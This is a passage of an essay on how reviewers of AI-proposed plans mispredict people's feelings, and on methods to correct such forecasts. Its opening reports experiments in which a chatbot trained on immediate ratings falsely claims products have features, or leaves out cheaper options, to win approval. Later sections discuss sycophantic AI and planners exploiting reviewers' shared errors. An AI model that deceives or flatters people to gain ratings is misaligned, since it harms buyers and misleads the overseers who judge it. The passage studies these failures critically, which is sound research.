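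Their chatbot had information about three products. The customer needed one particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and wanted to pay as little as possible for it. In training, a larger language model played the customer and gave the ratings. A purchase was worth −1 if the product lacked the feature. Otherwise it was worth the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best buy was worth 1, and buying nothing was worth 0.

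In one version of the experiment, training on immediate ratings produced an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average purchase value of −0.71. The chatbot often claimed that products had the feature when they did not. Training with simulated outcomes produced a lower average rating, 0.41, but a higher average purchase value, 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use one of two chatbots, each trained by one of the methods. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature they needed. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

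| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants initially liked the two chatbots about equally, so no one could have told from their first ratings which one would mislead them. Among those who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction before the outcome did not correlate significantly with the value of the decision.

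Showing raters an outcome did not expose every problem. In one simulated conversation, the retrained chatbot described a $950 dishwasher with adjustable racks but did not mention a $770 one that also had them. The customer bought the more expensive one, and checking that machine alone would have revealed no problem. Similarly, a reviewer who learned only how the chosen plan turned out would not find out whether a better one had been available.

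The customers were mistaken about facts, such as whether a television had 8K resolution. So the experiment shows that training on early approval can produce bad advice, but not that a planner would exploit errors in predicting feelings. It might exploit those more easily than factual errors, since a reviewer can't look up how residents will feel.

### Liking an AI adviser and benefiting from it

Reviewers also have to predict what life with the AI adviser would be like, and some may already use a similar system. Several studies suggest that liking an AI's advice is weak evidence of benefiting from it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a British trial with 2,302 participants, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75 percent said they had followed its advice, but following it did not improve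 their well-being. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* reports that the follow-up came two weeks later, which is early to judge advice about a career.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long trial with AI that either sought a relationship with its users or avoided one. The relationship-seeking AI raised people's mood during conversations by about 2.5 percentage points more than the other AI did. The advantage shrank as the conversations went on, and people's psychosocial health did not improve.

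In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could give users false beliefs or lead them to hand over their moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. A few users sent messages that the AI had written for them and immediately regretted it. The researchers could detect regret only when a user expressed it later in the same conversation.

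People also seem to like an AI that agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) rated a strongly sycophantic AI higher on respect (4.47) than an objective one (3.66).

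However, agreeable advice can still be useful. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people choices from a set of 30 tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Their chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the choice a person was leaning towards. Talking to it still moved people away from their initial leanings by an average of 0.22 standard deviations. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. People found a more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82.3 percent expected the chatbot to push people further towards their initial choices.

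People may want agreement when they talk about themselves but information when they are deciding how to divide money. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice if it came with a bad justification. This finding is reassuring only if people can recognise a bad justification, which may be hard when it concerns a society nobody has lived in.

Liang and colleagues blame mistaken predictions for the problem they found, but they do not cite research on affective forecasting. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) draws on one part of that research, the work on projection bias. Participants made economic choices and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, with a bonus for accuracy. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.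 Individuals also tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose what they had chosen themselves. Those with more experience of AI were no more accurate.

He and colleagues show in a model that such people will let an AI decide too often. Making the AI better aligned can even harm them, because they may respond by handing over decisions they would still make better themselves. Similarly, a reviewer might approve of the adviser because she imagines it giving the advice she would give, and this would make her favour the plan more. But the experiment covered choices about money, not advice about how to live.

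### Other reasons, critics and averages

Reviewers may reject a world even if its residents would be content, for example because the residents could not refuse to move. A high rejection rate therefore wouldn't show that the reviewers had mispredicted anything. The selection problem would remain, because it applies to anything reviewers have to estimate, including how fair a plan would be.

Critics in an open agency might also catch errors before the panel votes. They could check whether the communities would have enough doctors, or point out that a description never mentions the evenings. This should reduce mistakes about what would happen. Critics would have more trouble checking a forecast of feelings, because there are no residents to ask. Drexler considers poorly explained plans good candidates for rejection. Rejecting them is sensible, but it also rewards a planner for explaining a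 bad plan persuasively.

Critics help less if they make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems may share training data, training methods and even an underlying model, and that human reviewers share biases too. They imagine ten research papers that all find an AI system safe but rely on the same unproven assumption. Likewise, ten critics who relied on the same survey of retired people could all conclude that residents will be content.

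Errors that differ between reviewers do partly cancel when the panel averages its forecasts. One reviewer may dread small communities because she grew up in a gossiping village, while another remembers his village fondly. If the individual errors are unrelated,

variance of the average error = shared variance + individual variance / number of reviewers

Suppose each reviewer's error has a variance of 1. If the errors are independent, the average error of a panel of 100 has a variance of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 0.1. If half the variance comes from an error that all reviewers share, the variance of the average is 0.5 + 0.5/100 = 0.505, and the standard deviation is 0.71. Ten thousand reviewers would do hardly any better, because everyone makes the shared error in the same direction, so averaging doesn't reduce it.

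Whether reviewers share the same errors affects the score of the best-looking of 100 plans. If their errors are entirely independent, averaging removes nearly all the error from that plan's score. If half the error variance is shared, the plan scores about 3.1, of which 1.0 is still error. A planner trained on the panel's average rating would also gain little from one reviewer's quirks but a lot from mistakes they all make.

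In 1991, only about a fifth of the squared error in East Germans' forecasts came from optimism they had in common, but that shared optimism still made the average forecast almost a point too high. The reviewers would probably share some errors too, because they all know a society in which most adults work for pay, and none has lived in the one they are judging. If nearly all of them expected residents to be miserable, their agreement could come from that common background.

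## Ways to correct a forecast and what each requires

Averaging a panel's forecasts cannot remove an error that all its members make, so reviewers need other corrections. Filling in a diary of an ordinary day or judging each plan on its own may help, but both still require reviewers to imagine the new life. A simpler method is to ask someone who is already living it.

### Asking someone who has been there

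In what psychologists call surrogation, a person finds out how someone else felt about something and uses that to forecast her own feelings. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Daniel Gilbert, Matthew Killingsworth, Rebecca Eyre and Timothy Wilson tested the method on 33 female students, each of whom had a five-minute speed date with a male student. According to *Time*, some of the women first saw the man's photograph and a short profile, with details such as his age, home town and favourite film, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him, from 1 to 100. After making their predictions, the women received the information they had missed, so they all knew the same things before the date.

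According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, women's errors in predicting how much they would enjoy a date were about half as large when they had seen another woman's rating of a date with the same man instead of his profile. Yet 75 percent of the women thought the profile was the better guide to the date they had just had, and 84 percent thought so for a future date.

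In a second experiment, 88 students wrote a story that would supposedly reveal their personality type. Half read descriptions of three types, while the other half learned only how one student had felt on being assigned the least flattering type. The researchers then assigned that type to everyone. Forecasting errors were 63 percent smaller among students who knew the other student's reaction, but most of the 63 people who later heard about the experiment expected the descriptions to be more useful.

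Another person's report of how an experience felt can reflect things that a description of the experience leaves out. In *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, Walsh and Ayton (2009) describe an experiment in which people received a prize and then did a tedious task. People who knew only how an earlier participant had felt predicted their own feelings accurately. Those who knew what the prize was predicted badly, arguably because they pictured the prize and did not allow for the task.

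The method works best when people react alike. If the people asked are typical of those who will have the experience,

typical error = σ × √(1 + 1/n)

where σ is the standard deviation of people's reactions and n is the number of people asked. If σ is 10 points out of 100, one stranger's report will be off by about 14 points, and the average of 25 reports by about 10. Someone whose own forecast would be off by 20 points should therefore ask even a single stranger. If reactions vary widely, other people's reports help less. Gilbert told Lambert (2010), in *Pleasure by Proxy*, that the report must also be recent, because people remember poorly how happy they were.

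Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues (2015) found in *Predicting what we will like* that a stranger's report can be just as useful as a friend's. People tend to think the friend's would be more useful. In a grant report to the US National Science Foundation, the researchers say that people in Korea also made too little use of others' reports.

Outside the laboratory, people usually have a description of the outcome as well as reports from others who have experienced it. Walsh and Ayton asked 591 people, nearly all of them students, to imagine having a chronic illness and to predict their happiness a year later on a scale from 1 to 9. Ten kidney patients had reported an average happiness of 6.5.

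| What participants learned | Predicted happiness |
| --- | --- |
| Only the patients' average | 5.69 |
| The patients' average and a description of kidney disease | 4.36 |
| Only the description | 3.83 |

Participants who saw only the patients' average had an error of 0.81 points, compared with 2.67 for those who saw only the description. When participants had both, the error was still 2.14. In later experiments with an invented disease, people gave an average from 1,000 patients no more weight than an average from ten. None of the participants developed the illness, so their accuracy could be measured only against what ten other people said.

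A false report can influence people too. When Walsh and Ayton made up an average of 2.5 for kidney patients, people who also read the description predicted 3.36. In *Sick but satisfied*, adding high satisfaction to an illness description made people more likely to prefer a longer life in poor health to a shorter one in full health. Reviewers would probably raise their forecasts if they read in a plan that residents would rate their lives 8 out of 10, even if nobody had asked any residents.

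Forecasters can't ask residents about a world nobody has lived in. They could ask people in a pilot town where nobody works, but the first residents would probably be volunteers who liked the idea, and they could report only on their first months. The residents' friends elsewhere would also still have jobs, so forecasters would learn little from these reports about life in a whole region where nobody works.

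### Recalling an earlier recovery

Peter Ubel, George Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson (2005) tried to correct forecasts about disability without relying on anyone else's report. They asked people to think about how their feelings about a past upsetting event had changed, then judge what life with a disability would be like. They compared this with exercises that broaden attention by having people consider the parts of life that a disability does not affect.

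Walsh and Ayton report that recalling past adaptation made people's forecasts less gloomy, while broadening their attention beyond the event had little effect. Three other studies also found that broader attention had little effect on forecasts about health. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) note that it had more effect on football fans' forecasts, perhaps because a game changes little about the rest of the week.

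The exercise can also make people too hopeful. Peeters, Smith and colleagues followed people with new disabilities in two studies. Participants expected to improve significantly on all three measures but reported little improvement. This conflicts with the German panel, in which newly disabled people expected too little recovery. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* suggests that the patients, who were recovering from surgery, may have got better but judged themselves by a higher standard, which would hide the improvement.

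The reviewer needs only a memory of having recovered from something to do this exercise. But she also has to know whether people would adapt to the new circumstance, and she can't learn that from her own recovery. If she got over a divorce, she knows that her feelings can fade, but not whether residents would get used to having no work or no privacy. The exercise would make her forecast milder whether or not people would adapt to the plan. Even an accurate forecast would leave open whether contentment that comes from adaptation should count in a plan's favour. *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation* examines this moral question for health spending.

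### Subtracting past errors

Statistical correction leaves the forecaster's imagination alone and adjusts its result. Someone collects past forecasts for a class of similar events, compares them with what people later reported, and works out the average error. Then

corrected forecast = new forecast − average past error

In the Harvard housing lottery, for example, forecasts for the undesirable houses were too low by an average of 1.94. If next year's students predict 3.5, the corrected forecast is 3.5 + 1.94 = 5.44. That is probably much closer to the truth, because the houses, the students and the question would be nearly the same. Planners correct road and railway budgets in a similar way, by adding the typical overrun on past projects.

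The figures from East Germany allow a rough test of what happens when circumstances change. Suppose someone had corrected each year's average forecast by the error in the previous year's forecast.

| Forecast made in | Original error | Error after correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | +0.64 | −0.29 |
| 1993 | +0.33 | −0.31 |
| 1994 | +0.03 | −0.30 |

The correction would have helped in 1992, made almost no difference in 1993 and spoiled a nearly perfect forecast in 1994. Nobody could have made it at the time, because the error in the 1991 forecasts was unknown until 1996.

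It is unclear which past errors to use to correct a forecast about an event without precedent. Suppose reviewers predict that ending paid work would lower life satisfaction by 0.3 points on a 0-to-10 scale. The German data contain at least three classes that might be comparable.

| Comparable class | Average past error | Corrected forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who lost a job for any reason | −0.21 | −0.09 |
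| People who lost a job in a plant closure | −0.49 | +0.19 |
| East Germans after reunification, 1991 | +0.93 | −1.23 |

Depending on the class of past errors used to correct the forecast, the plan would be predicted to make residents slightly happier, hardly affect them or make them much less happy. There is a case for each class, because residents would lose their jobs, through no fault of their own, in a change that reached everyone. The first two errors come from people who had already lost their jobs when they made their forecasts, so those errors are a doubtful guide for correcting the forecasts of people who only imagine losing theirs. With student housing, a researcher could check which class of past errors gave the best predictions, but she could not do that for the end of paid work until people had lived through it.

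Forecasters could ask residents of a pilot town how they feel about living there. If those residents had recorded their forecasts before moving, forecasters could also measure how far those forecasts were off. The errors would apply to similar towns, though not necessarily to a whole region.

### Reversing the proposal

In a 2006 article on human enhancement, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for status quo bias, an unjustified preference for the way things are. Someone who rejects a change to something that can go up or down then considers a change in the opposite direction. If she thinks that would be bad too, she must believe that the present level is about the best available, and Bostrom and Ord think she should explain why. If she can't, she has reason to suspect that she prefers the present level only because it is the present one.

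Suppose a reviewer rejects a cut in the working week from 40 hours to 20. Bostrom and Ord would ask her about a 60-hour week. If she rejects that as well, she needs a reason for thinking that 40 hours is about right, because that would be a remarkable coincidence. Bostrom and Ord accept that she may have one, since a change can be costly or risky in itself and people may have adapted to the present level.

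Bostrom and Ord describe a second version for cases in which someone gives such a reason. In their example, a poison in the water will make everyone slightly less intelligent, and a permanent treatment can raise intelligence by just enough to make up for it. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone is about to become more intelligent than before. Hardly anyone would want to put poison back in the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that anyone who would not put it back has little reason to oppose raising intelligence in the first place, unless it matters how the change comes about.

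They argue for the test but offer no experiment showing that people who use it predict their feelings better. The main objection is that preferring what already exists need not be a bias. Jacob Nebel (2015), building on work by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, argues that people can reasonably value a particular thing for itself and so decline to swap it for something slightly better. Parents, for example, do not want to exchange their child for a more talented one. The objection is strong when a plan would break up villages or friendships, but weak when it would change the length of the working week, because few people value a 40-hour week for itself.

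Reviewers can apply the test to a world nobody has lived in, but only if the plan changes something that could also be changed in the opposite direction. The panel's plan changes many things at once, so reviewers would have to test each change separately. Separate tests would miss how the changes affect one another. For example, losing one's colleagues may matter less in a community of 150 people who know each other.

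Passing the test also shows little about how someone would judge a large change. A reviewer who would welcome a 30-hour week has no general attachment to the present, but she may still be far too pessimistic about a week without any work. The test does not correct a reviewer who likes a plan too much.

### Letting a machine predict

An AI model could predict residents' feelings from the plan's description, perhaps without some of the reviewers' mistakes. Early evidence comes from *Learning Other People's Preference* (Zou and Bhatia, 2020), in which participants saw how another person had rated some foods and predicted that person's ratings of other foods. A machine learning system that represented each food by how people use its name in text predicted the ratings better than the participants did. Participants who relied more on their own tastes, a mistake that resembles projection bias, made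 worse predictions.

Language models have since done well on tests of emotional intelligence. In a 2025 study, the psychologist Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave five standard tests to six models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A typical question describes a situation and asks what the person in it is most likely to feel, or how best to respond. The models averaged 81 percent correct, compared with 56 percent for people in earlier studies. But theory or expert opinion determines the correct answers, so the result shows that the models' answers match what psychologists expect people to feel. Many studies of affective forecasting found that such expectations were wrong when people made the predictions.

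In another 2025 study, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked four language models to predict the self-reported life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries from information about their lives. The models picked up broad patterns, such as the links with income and health, but their predictions were worse for countries that were poorly represented in their training data. Adding research findings from those places helped but did not close the gap. The researchers also concluded from an experiment that the models relied more on similar wording than on an understanding of the concepts.

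Both studies used models that are now well behind the best ones, so newer models might do better at either task. But neither study had the models predict how people's feelings would change after an event that had yet to happen, which is the kind of forecast that matters to reviewers. The survey covered people in existing societies, and the models already had trouble with the less familiar ones. A society without precedent would not be in the training data at all.

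A better test could use a large change that happens after a model's training data ends, such as a new law or the closure of a big employer. Before the change, researchers would collect forecasts from the model and from the people affected. A year later, they would compare both with what those people reported. If the model did well on many such changes, its forecast for the next similar one would deserve some trust. Its forecasts for a region without paid work would still have to rely on what people have written about unemployment, retirement and utopias. And if developers trained the planner to score well with this model, the planner could exploit the model's mistakes just as it could exploit the reviewers'.
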